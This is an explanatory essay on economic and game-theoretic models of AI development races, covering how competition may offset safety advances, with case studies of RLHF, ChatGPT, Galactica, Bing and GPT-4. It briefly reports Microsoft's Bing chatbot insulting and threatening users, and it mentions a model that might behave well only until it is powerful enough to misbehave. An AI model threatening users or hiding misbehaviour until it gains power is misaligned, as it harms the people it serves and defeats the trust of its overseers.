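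This problem disappears at the upper limit when each firm can see the other stop, but it returns when firms notice late. Until the rival notices, a firm that has stopped sees its profits shrink while the hazard continues. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard is so high that both firms would be better off stopping immediately. Each firm's payoff is 10 if they stop together and about 1.2 if they race for ever. A firm that stops alone, and whose rival never finds out, gets about 0.7, so it does better to keep racing.

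In this example, racing forever makes a disaster certain, and it is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. If the news travels faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, though they may stop too late because each would rather the other stopped first. At this hazard, however, a disaster takes only one unit of time to arrive on average. News would have to take more than 15 times as long, so slow news alone would rarely keep these two firms racing.

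Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be the kind that never stops. If news takes one unit of time on average to arrive, every equilibrium is a race to disaster when each firm thinks the other is less than 11% likely to be willing to stop. The threshold is this low only because racing is so dangerous in the example.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can make things worse. If each firm thinks there is a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop, an average delay of three units allows an equilibrium in which willing firms stop together at once. With a delay of one unit, that equilibrium disappears because a firm loses little by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped, so both wait. With a delay of half a unit, a firm gains by stopping first instead of racing on, because a willing rival would follow quickly.

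### More firms, more speed

Fudenberg and Koh's main model has two firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets the number vary. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, and safety, which lowers the chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and with a higher risk.

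They also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of the technology to the firm that builds it first turns from positive to negative, yet the firms still race. In the University of Chicago's article about the research, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

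Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. For a firm with no rivals, developing the technology has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it wouldn't go ahead. But if four other firms are going ahead, the firm faces the expected loss of 8 whether or not it joins them. Joining as an equal fifth gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, which adds 0.6 × 10 / 5 = 1.2 to its expected value, provided that its joining doesn't change the risk.

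Such a firm can sincerely say that it adds little or no risk while it takes part in a gamble it would refuse on its own. A fixed tolerance for the risk a company itself adds (its per-decision risk) would therefore do little to limit total risk. The tolerance would also become easier to meet as more rivals joined, since each could point to the risk the others already pose.

Extra resources always bring the technology forward, but their effect on risk also depends on the critical number of firms. Below that number they lower the risk, because the firms put part of the money into safety, and above it they raise the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This advice depends on knowing which side of the critical number the industry is on, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be for the firms.

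### Three labs in eighteen months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three AI companies. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start gives a company two and a half times a given rival's odds of winning.

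Slowing down lowers the risk because it gives safety research more time. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. If one rule binds all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for getting the profits a month later. A lab that slows down alone removes only the part of the hazard that comes from its own research but bears the whole cost of waiting, which raises the required reduction to 0.75 points. The head start it would lose adds another 7.5 points. A racing lab therefore refuses any month of delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 8.3 points, 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

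| Arrangement | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same research share for all three | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

Gan's inputs are scenario judgments, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about advanced AI. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the pull of the prize to produce that figure. The top row of the table therefore follows from this assumption, and the rows below it show the model's results.

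For the same reason, the model can't show that competition for the prize drives real companies. Gan calculates that removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the hazard its own research adds, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The results also depend on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 points, to 3.8%. If it is 75%, the rule lowers the risk by 69 points. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of the prize reproduces the assumed race.

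In this model, the extra risk a racing lab will accept to finish a month sooner is fixed, but its total risk is not. The amount it will accept per month depends on the number of labs, the prize and the discount rate, and not on the state of safety research, so better safety changes the total risk. Gan calculates what would happen if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The labs would respond by putting the other 75% into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, so the extra speed would offset only part of the safety gain. With the same 25% spent on safety and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%.

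Adding labs makes the race worse here too. Two labs spend 11% of their computing power on research and run a 53% risk, while four or five spend the maximum of 95% and run an 81% risk.

### Whether rivals follow a company that slows down

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down, and all can end up better off. Gan is less hopeful. If one of his three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule that binds everyone would achieve. How rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize compared with the rest of a lab's value. If the prize is relatively small, they speed up.

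Neither model is conclusive about real companies, but in both, how much one company's caution achieves depends on how its rivals respond. If a company with a fixed risk tolerance slows down and its rivals don't, it keeps its own risk constant but loses ground, and the risk to everyone else falls much less than that sacrifice would suggest.

Sharing research might remove the problem. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. All of them would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong's model differs because teams that are exactly level can still pull ahead by dropping their precautions, so they take none. Real publication is slower and less complete than in Gan's model, and Gan notes that findings would also reach foreign competitors, which his model leaves out.

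### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promises four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they follow its intentions, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although according to its text "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

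Gan's main point is that the accord doesn't limit development speed. Each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before, so in his model the race continues at the same pace. The audits could still lower the risk by making companies put more into safety, but the 53.6% in his calculation suggests how far that would go if research stayed free. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would race somewhat faster, which would cancel 26–34% of the gain. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each company choose its own speed.

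This reading assumes that the labs are already racing as hard as the prize makes worthwhile. If some are holding back for other reasons, such as fear of an accident they would be blamed for, an outside auditor might change more than Gan's model allows. He says the model doesn't measure how well the monitoring works. It also leaves out that audits could show rivals that a company really has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, that would shorten the delay before a stop becomes known. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals would learn little from it.

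### What people did in a simulated race

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and the two split the prize if they were level.

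Only players who won or drew could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. Participants in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. A participant with a fixed risk tolerance of 30% would choose Unsafe in half of the rounds when the maximum was 60%, but in only a third of them when it was 90%. Instead, the 90% group ran about one and a half times the risk of the 60% group. This doesn't fit a fixed risk tolerance unless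 the tolerance was so high that it never limited participants' choices.

The findings about rivalry come from analyses that the researchers added afterwards. The clearest finding is that participants copied each other. If a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The finding in the title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, as expected when Unsafe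 is the faster way to advance.

The copying is better evidence than the effect of falling behind, but it is also a correlation, because both players' choices depend on what happened earlier in their race. If companies behave similarly, a company that cut its precautions would lead others to cut theirs, much as the second team does in Armstrong's model when it sees a chance to overtake. However, the participants played for small sums, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. In the models, a catastrophe hurts every firm, so each firm has a reason to care about its rivals' precautions that the participants did not have.

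## A safety breakthrough shared by competing developers

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a hypothetical in which researchers find a way to align many, but not all, AI systems with a small loss of performance. They share it with every relevant company and government, yet several years later the systems that companies release are just as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation, a small group that builds software for studying competition in AI, made the app with Robert Trager, a professor at Oxford. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model behind the app and explains that competing companies can use the whole safety improvement to increase performance.

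### The trade-off curve

Each developer in the model chooses a point on a curve that gives the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. Accepting more risk brings a more capable system if no disaster happens.

A breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer than before. The developer can then move along the new curve to higher performance, which helps it beat its rivals but loses some or all of that safety gain. The movement stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. This boundary plays the same role as the capability ceiling in Trammell's model.

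An invented example shows how large the offset can be. Two equal firms compete for a prize worth 1, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and its odds of avoiding one are the level of safety technology divided by its performance. With technology 3 and performance 1, the odds are 3 to 1, so the risk is 25%. Firms can raise performance at no cost up to a limit of 2. If a disaster happens, nobody collects the prize. Careless firms mind only that, while careful firms also count the disaster as a loss as large as the prize.

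| Safety technology | Careful firms: performance | Careful firms: risk | Careless firms: performance | Careless firms: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 25% | 2 | 25% |
| 12 | 2 | 14% | 2 | 14% |

When technology doubles from 3 to 6, the careful firms could stay at performance 1 and cut the risk to 14%. Instead they double their performance, and the risk stays at 25%. Only ratios matter in the example, so when both firms double their performance along with the technology, each has the same chance of winning and the same risk as before. Neither firm had a reason to change its performance before the doubling, so neither has one after it. Together they behave as if they had a fixed risk tolerance of 25%, although neither has a target. The 25% comes from rivalry, since a firm with no competitor could collect the prize with very little performance and almost no risk.

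When technology doubles again, from 6 to 12, the firms are already at the limit and the risk falls to 14%. So a breakthrough that doubles safety technology does not lower the risk at first, while one that quadruples it cuts the risk by almost half. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern, in which total safety rises only once alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary.

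The careless firms are at the limit from the start, so the first doubling cuts their risk from 40% to 25% with no offset. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, and that small improvements risk encouraging recklessness in safety-conscious companies. The careful firms start out safer, but the first doubling removes that advantage because they use it to move up to the limit too.

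Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement might encourage researchers to push the limit out, which would offset some of the benefit, though probably less than at companies far from the limit. Ordinary progress can also raise the limit. If it rises to 4, the careless firms go to performance 3 with technology 3, where the risk is 50%, and to performance 4 with technology 6, where the risk is 40%. The breakthrough still lowers their risk, but they now offset part of the benefit by raising performance.

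### Who gets the breakthrough, and what it covers

Modeling Cooperation lists three cases in which safety research can still reduce risk. The first is an insight that works less well at higher performance, so a company that responds by building a stronger system loses the benefit. Trammell's example is a technique that protects only modest systems. The second is a breakthrough that only the leader receives. The third is an improvement to a laggard's safety when the leader is already at its boundary and can't respond by going further.

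Keeping the breakthrough from a rival may not lower risk much. In the example with careful firms, giving technology 6 to only one of two equal firms lowers the risk from 25% to 24%. That firm's risk falls to 22%, but its rival's risk rises to 27% because the rival raises its performance to keep up.

An offset of more than 100% is possible in the safety-performance model, but Modeling Cooperation calls it highly unlikely in practice. It requires two quite restrictive assumptions, that the improvement works at every level of performance and that one particular formula determines who wins the race. This judgement applies only to that model. In Trammell's model, a developer offsets more than the whole gain even without a race to win, and three of the five people behind the safety-performance model found reversals in another model.

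### Two states and a technology they don't yet understand

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper marked as preliminary, models two states racing to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may gain a level after each period. In every period it can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its knowledge level. A more capable version is more likely to win the race. The most capable version a state can build is also the most dangerous, while one a level below is safer because the state understands it better. A state at level 3, however, has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

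A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by the enmity between them, which is always less than 1. A state that waits may learn to deploy safely, but its rival may win the race in the meantime.

The table gives the chance that a race ends in disaster when one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. It uses Stafford and colleagues' formulas and the settings they chose for their charts. Where several equilibria exist, it uses the safest, as they do.

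| Risk each time a state deploys its most capable version | Risk over the whole race, enmity 0.3 | Risk over the whole race, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 9% | 10% | 10% |

At an enmity of 0.3 and a deployment risk of 22%, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version that they understand better. Shared research that lowers the risk of the most capable version to 18% would make no difference if the states kept to these plans, because neither was going to use that version. But at 18% both would use it once they were level. The leader foresees this more dangerous tie and deploys its weaker version at once to win before the laggard catches up, which more than doubles the risk over the whole race.

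The next advance lowers the deployment risk from 18% to 16% and removes the remaining restraint. Once the deployment risk is below about 17%, both states deploy their most capable version from the beginning, and the risk over the race reaches 17%. Further research then lowers the risk over the race, because the states have no restraint left to give up. The deployment risk has to fall to about 9% before the race is as safe as it was at 18%. Even at a deployment risk of 5%, the lowest the charts cover, the race is slightly more dangerous than it was at 22%.

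States with an enmity of 0.6 deploy their most capable versions at all four levels of risk in the table, because they fear losing more. They would start holding back only if the deployment risk exceeded about 30%. The same research that makes the less hostile race more dangerous therefore makes this one safer. Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, but makes safety improvements more likely to reduce it. Carelessness has the same effect in the safety-performance model, for much the same reason.

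They prove a version of this reversal for two equally advanced states when the weaker technology is moderately effective and carries little risk. For unequal states, they rely on numerical calculations. The result also holds when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and when more than two states compete. The jumps in the table are probably larger than they would be in reality, because a state with only three levels of knowledge can change its plans only in big steps.

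Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial advance in safety could persuade them to go ahead while large risks remain. Researchers might therefore sometimes do better to share their work only once it reduces the risk substantially, or to improve a less powerful version that states could use instead. Stafford and colleagues warn, however, against concluding that sharing safety research is always harmful. Waiting does harm if states are already deploying the dangerous version, so the advice is useful only to researchers who know whether states are holding back.

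### When extra performance costs money

In the invented example, performance costs the companies nothing until they reach the limit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that each buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. As before, a company's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The chance of avoiding a disaster depends on safety and can fall as performance rises.

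Jensen and colleagues mainly vary the price of computing power, but their formulas also apply to a shared breakthrough. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power a company uses for them, and that the odds of avoiding a disaster halve when performance doubles. Two identical companies each start with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which they count as a loss as large as the prize. A breakthrough then doubles the safety each gets from a given amount of computing power. If they kept their plans, each one's risk would fall to 5.3%. Instead, each cuts its computing power for safety by 23% and raises the amount for performance by about half. Each one's risk falls only to 7.2%, so these changes cancel about 40% of the possible reduction.

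The offset is partial because the companies must pay for the extra performance, while the prize stays the same size. In the earlier example, performance was free, and only the risk kept the careful firms from doubling their performance.

Cheaper computing power doesn't favour either kind of spending, so its effect depends on how quickly safety gets harder as systems improve. Under the same square-root assumption, suppose that a company doubles both its safety and its performance computing power:

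- If doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, the odds stay where they were.
- If doubling performance cuts the odds to a quarter, they fall by 29%.
- If doubling performance cuts the odds by only 29%, they rise by 19%.

Jensen and colleagues find that for identical companies, cheaper computing power lowers safety if the difficulty of safety rises faster than the rate that would keep the odds of a safe outcome constant, and raises safety if it rises more slowly.

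A subsidy for one company can also backfire. A small subsidy may lower safety, but a large enough one brings the risk close to zero, because the rival can't compete and the subsidised company can be careful and still win. This assumes that companies improve performance only to raise their chance of winning. If they also valued having advanced AI sooner, the leader would have a reason to keep improving performance. Subsidising the more safety-conscious company, which Jensen and colleagues define as the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, is unreliable too. If the companies' beliefs differ only modestly, the subsidy can push the rival to take more risk to catch up, and the overall risk may be higher than if the rival had been subsidised instead.

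They checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of settings, and they describe the results as robust observations, not mathematical proofs. In a summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doubts that price changes alone are a promising way to improve safety. He thinks discounts for companies that pass a safety audit are probably much better. An audit at least attaches a condition to the money, whereas a company can spend all of a general discount on performance.

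### Cheaper precautions in the 2016 race

A shared breakthrough has no offset at all in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which full precautions cost a team one unit of capability. To represent a cheap alignment method, let safety have a price, so that a team's score is its capability minus the price times its safety. If the leader chooses safety s, the next team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s minus the lead divided by the price. Repeating the earlier calculation gives the leader's safety as

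safety = lead / (price × enmity)

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, halving the price from its original value of 1 doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the risk of disaster from 70% to 40%. At a price of 0.3, the leader takes full precautions and the risk disappears.

The breakthrough has this effect because it makes cutting safety less rewarding. Without it, a team that gives up 0.1 of its safety gains 0.1 in score. If the breakthrough halves the score a team loses by being safe, the same cut gains only 0.05, so a rival has to take a much greater risk to overtake the leader. The leader can then be more careful without losing.

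The leader's score doesn't change, because it gives up 0.3 of its capability (its lead divided by the enmity) both before and after the breakthrough. It is following the safety-budget rule, and its budget depends on its rivals, not on the state of safety research. Every team gets the more efficient safety method, but the speed of the race stays the same.

The improvement also holds on average. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, halving the score a team gives up for a given level of safety lowers the average risk from 42% to 23% when everyone knows every team's capability. With five teams, the risk falls from 67% to 45%. This change has the same effect as doubling every team's capability, and therefore every lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a version of the same race with a setting that works in this way. Raising it reduces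 the share of its score that a firm is likely to sacrifice for a given level of safety.

This favourable result depends on the leader gaining nothing from extra performance. In this model, the highest score always wins, and the prize is the same whatever the size of the lead. If a bigger lead improved the leader's chance of winning, as in the race modelled by Emery-Xu and colleagues, it would have a reason to use some of the saving to go faster.

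### Where the saving goes

Redwood Research suggests measuring how much a safety measure slows a company down, compared with how fast it would progress if it ignored the risk from its own AI. Suppose a company accepts a 20% slowdown for safety, and a shared breakthrough then gives the same protection with a 10% slowdown. The careful firms in the safety-performance example would use the regained speed to improve performance. Jensen's companies would use part of it for performance and the rest to lower risk. The leader in the 2016 race would still accept a 20% slowdown and get more protection from it.

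Which model fits depends on whether a company can turn a safety saving into performance and whether it gains from doing so. Companies at the performance boundary can't, and the leader in the 2016 race has no reason to. The 2016 assumption that the leader has nothing to gain looks the least realistic for AI companies, which earn more from better products even when they are ahead and can't be sure how far ahead they are. Computing power is also expensive, and a company can move it from safety work to training. A partial offset, as in Jensen's model, therefore seems the most plausible starting point, but its size depends on parameters that nobody has estimated for a real company.

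The best evidence would be a company's internal accounts from before and after a particular safety method began to take less computing power and staff time. They would show whether the company used what it saved to train stronger models or to do more safety work. Outsiders rarely see such records. If they can see that a company is holding back finished systems because of the risk, they know it could offset a safety improvement by releasing stronger systems, but not how much of its restraint it would drop.

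Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment offers a small-scale comparison, because lowering the maximum risk of a setback for both players resembles giving both a safety breakthrough. Players chose similarly at the 60% and 90% maximums, so they didn't offset that difference. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, which suggests some response to a much larger improvement, although the difference in later rounds wasn't statistically significant. That group could not have fully offset the improvement if the other groups took substantial risks, because even a player who always chose Unsafe ran a risk of only 10%, a limit that works like the performance boundary.

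Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled how more profitable strategies spread through a population. When profit strongly determined which strategies spread, always choosing Unsafe did best at the 10% maximum. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then respond to the opponent's choices, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and respond in the same way. Players under strong pressure to earn more would thus have taken more risks at the 60% maximum than at 90%. A version of the model with weak pressure and a lot of random variation fitted the real participants' choices much better. AI companies have far more at stake and more time to learn which strategies are profitable, so they may respond to a safety breakthrough more than the participants did.

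## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the launch of ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI's safety team worked on it so that models would do what people want, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022 and brought chatbots to a mass market. Some people in AI safety therefore think that it did more to speed AI up than to make it safe. It could have sped AI up by making models more useful or by making companies more comfortable with the risk of releasing them, and only the second involves risk tolerance.

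### How the technique works

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. This makes it good at continuing a passage but unreliable at following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI corrected this in its language model GPT-3, with the help of 40 contractors:

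1. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model then gave several answers to the same prompt, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. From rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer.
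3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human involved. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the first model so that its answers scored higher.

The researchers called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

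The safety results were more mixed. In tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased. It also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and removed much of it by mixing ordinary next-word training into the third step.

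OpenAI (2022) used the same method for ChatGPT, with conversations added to the training data. Contractors wrote these conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

As of 2026, human feedback is one of several training methods. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model judges answers against written principles and does part of the contractors' work. Direct preference optimisation, published in 2023, trains a model on ranked answers without a separate reward model. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. That training makes models more capable, but there is no particular reason to expect it to make them safer. Human feedback was meant to improve both capability and safety, so its effect on release decisions is hard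 to isolate.

### Spillover, offset and a test

Human feedback can bring a chatbot's release forward by making the chatbot more useful (spillover) or safe enough that a cautious company stops holding it back (an offset).

One way to tell these two channels apart is to ask whether the release would still have happened if the technique had improved only usefulness or only safety. Suppose a chatbot scores 4 for usefulness and gives a harmful answer to 4% of dangerous requests. Human feedback raises the score to 6 and cuts the rate to 2%. No company launches a chatbot that scores below 5, and a cautious company also won't launch one with a rate above 2%.

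| Company | Launches if only usefulness improves? | Launches if only safety improves? | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | Yes | No | Spillover |
| Cautious, and its chatbot already scored 6 | No | Yes | Offset |
| Cautious, and its chatbot scored 4 | No | No | Both together |

The last company launches only because both safety and usefulness improved, so there is no correct way to divide responsibility for the launch between them. Some changes also improve both. A chatbot that makes less up is safer and more useful, and a company that releases it for this reason may not know which improvement led to the release.

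### ChatGPT

ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. No public evidence indicates that OpenAI was holding the model back until the risk fell. John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about it, because the company had already trained the much stronger GPT-4. He said the 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tried ChatGPT early "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". OpenAI presented the launch as a free research preview, admitted that the chatbot would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and asked users to report problems.

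OpenAI had also let outsiders use a comparable model with less of this training. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post by Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early work on the technique, pointed out that software developers had been able to use text-davinci-002 since about March 2022. OpenAI had trained this GPT-3.5 model to imitate answers that people rated highly, without the reinforcement learning of the third step.

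On the other side, OpenAI's launch post lists the "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" from human feedback among the lessons behind ChatGPT's safety measures. A company may also be more careful with a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser than with a service for developers, because embarrassing answers reach the newspapers faster. But if human feedback had improved only safety, OpenAI would have had a harmless chatbot that followed instructions poorly, and little reason to release it. ChatGPT therefore looks mostly like spillover. OpenAI's conduct was close to the no-restraint rule, perhaps because it considered GPT-3.5 too weak to do much damage.

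### Galactica and Bing

Two weeks before ChatGPT launched, Meta released an online demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific work that could write papers and encyclopaedia articles. Silicon Republic reported that testers found it produced biased content that looked real but was "pseudo-science". According to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team paused the demo within three days and offered the models only to researchers who asked for them.

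Meta had not used any of the technique on Galactica, including its safety half. Ross Taylor of the Galactica team, quoted in Willison (2023), said that his eight-person team was overstretched and released a base model (one trained only to predict the next word) "without checks". The demo carried four warnings that the model might make things up. The lack of safety training did not delay the release, and one purpose of the demo was to find out what scientists would ask, which would help with later training, including training on human feedback.

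If reinforcement learning from human feedback had only made Galactica better at following instructions, the model would have produced false papers more readily, and Meta would probably still have withdrawn it. If the technique had only made Galactica less prone to invention, the demo might have stayed up. Its remaining errors would then have reached more people for longer, offsetting part of the safety gain. But the limit on risk came from public criticism after the launch, as in the cases of outside pressure that Redwood Research describes, not from a level that Meta had chosen beforehand.

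Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a similar case, except that Microsoft kept it online. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reported that by January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users and Microsoft, which had a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, was building OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, was soon insulting and threatening some users. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

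How Microsoft trained Bing's chatbot is not public. The online writer Gwern guessed that it had used ordinary training on chat transcripts instead of reinforcement learning from human feedback. If he was right, Bing shows that a company in a hurry would release a useful chatbot without the technique's safety benefits, which is more evidence against offset. If he was wrong, Bing shows that the technique did not guarantee good behaviour, and the test can't be applied because Microsoft had both halves. Either way, Microsoft released a chatbot that behaved visibly worse than ChatGPT, at a time when it saw a chance to take users from Google.

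### GPT-4's seven months

GPT-4 is the best candidate for offset, because OpenAI delayed its launch. According to the system card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements to the model before launching it in March 2023. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to look for problems, and it used human feedback as its main method of shaping the model's behaviour after the initial training. It also filtered the training data and built classifiers, programs that flag prohibited content.

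The system card compares two versions of GPT-4, which comes close to separating usefulness from safety. GPT-4-early was trained to follow instructions but had few safety measures. GPT-4-launch was trained further to be helpful and harmless, and had the other safeguards. Experts tested the early version, so OpenAI had a usable GPT-4 well before the public did. The early version could give more detailed guidance on illegal activities than the launch version, and it was better than earlier models at planning attacks. Schulman told Manke that releasing GPT-4 without any safeguards "could cause a lot of problems".

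The offset channel requires that usefulness alone not be enough for a release, and apparently it was not. Safety alone would not have been enough either, since the outside experts had trouble using the base model effectively. If OpenAI would have needed 12 months to make GPT-4 acceptable with filters and other kinds of training, human feedback brought the release forward by six months and exposed people to the remaining risks six months sooner. The true figure is unknown, and it could be zero if OpenAI would have launched in March whatever the state of the model.

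OpenAI describes the launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment, which is closer to a trade-off or a safety budget than to waiting until risk fell below a fixed limit. It also waited partly because of a concern separate from harm to GPT-4's users. OpenAI was worried about "acceleration risk", meaning that a launch could intensify the race between developers, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. It asked forecasters with good track records how to reduce this risk. They predicted that a further six months' delay would help, as would a quieter launch, but OpenAI still launched in March.

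Two other releases undercut OpenAI's delay of GPT-4. ChatGPT came out during the delay, and many people credit it with starting the race between Google and Microsoft that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had already been running on a version of it. Some of the public had therefore been using GPT-4 for about five weeks, in a product with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's restraint applied to its own product, and a partner with a different attitude to risk could undo much of it.

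### Christiano's defence

Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In his 2023 post he defends that work, mainly against the charge of spillover, but he does not think all research on human feedback is good for safety.

He argues that the work had benefits because researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can work productively on harder ones. He expects simple human feedback to fail eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. But more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, also train a model on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail.

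He gives several reasons why the cost was small:

- Human feedback did not matter much to AI companies' profits at the time, and training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.
- Someone else would have developed it once it became commercially important.
- Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should be small too.
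- Keeping models hard to use would hide how capable they were, and progress would then be faster and more abrupt when people found out.

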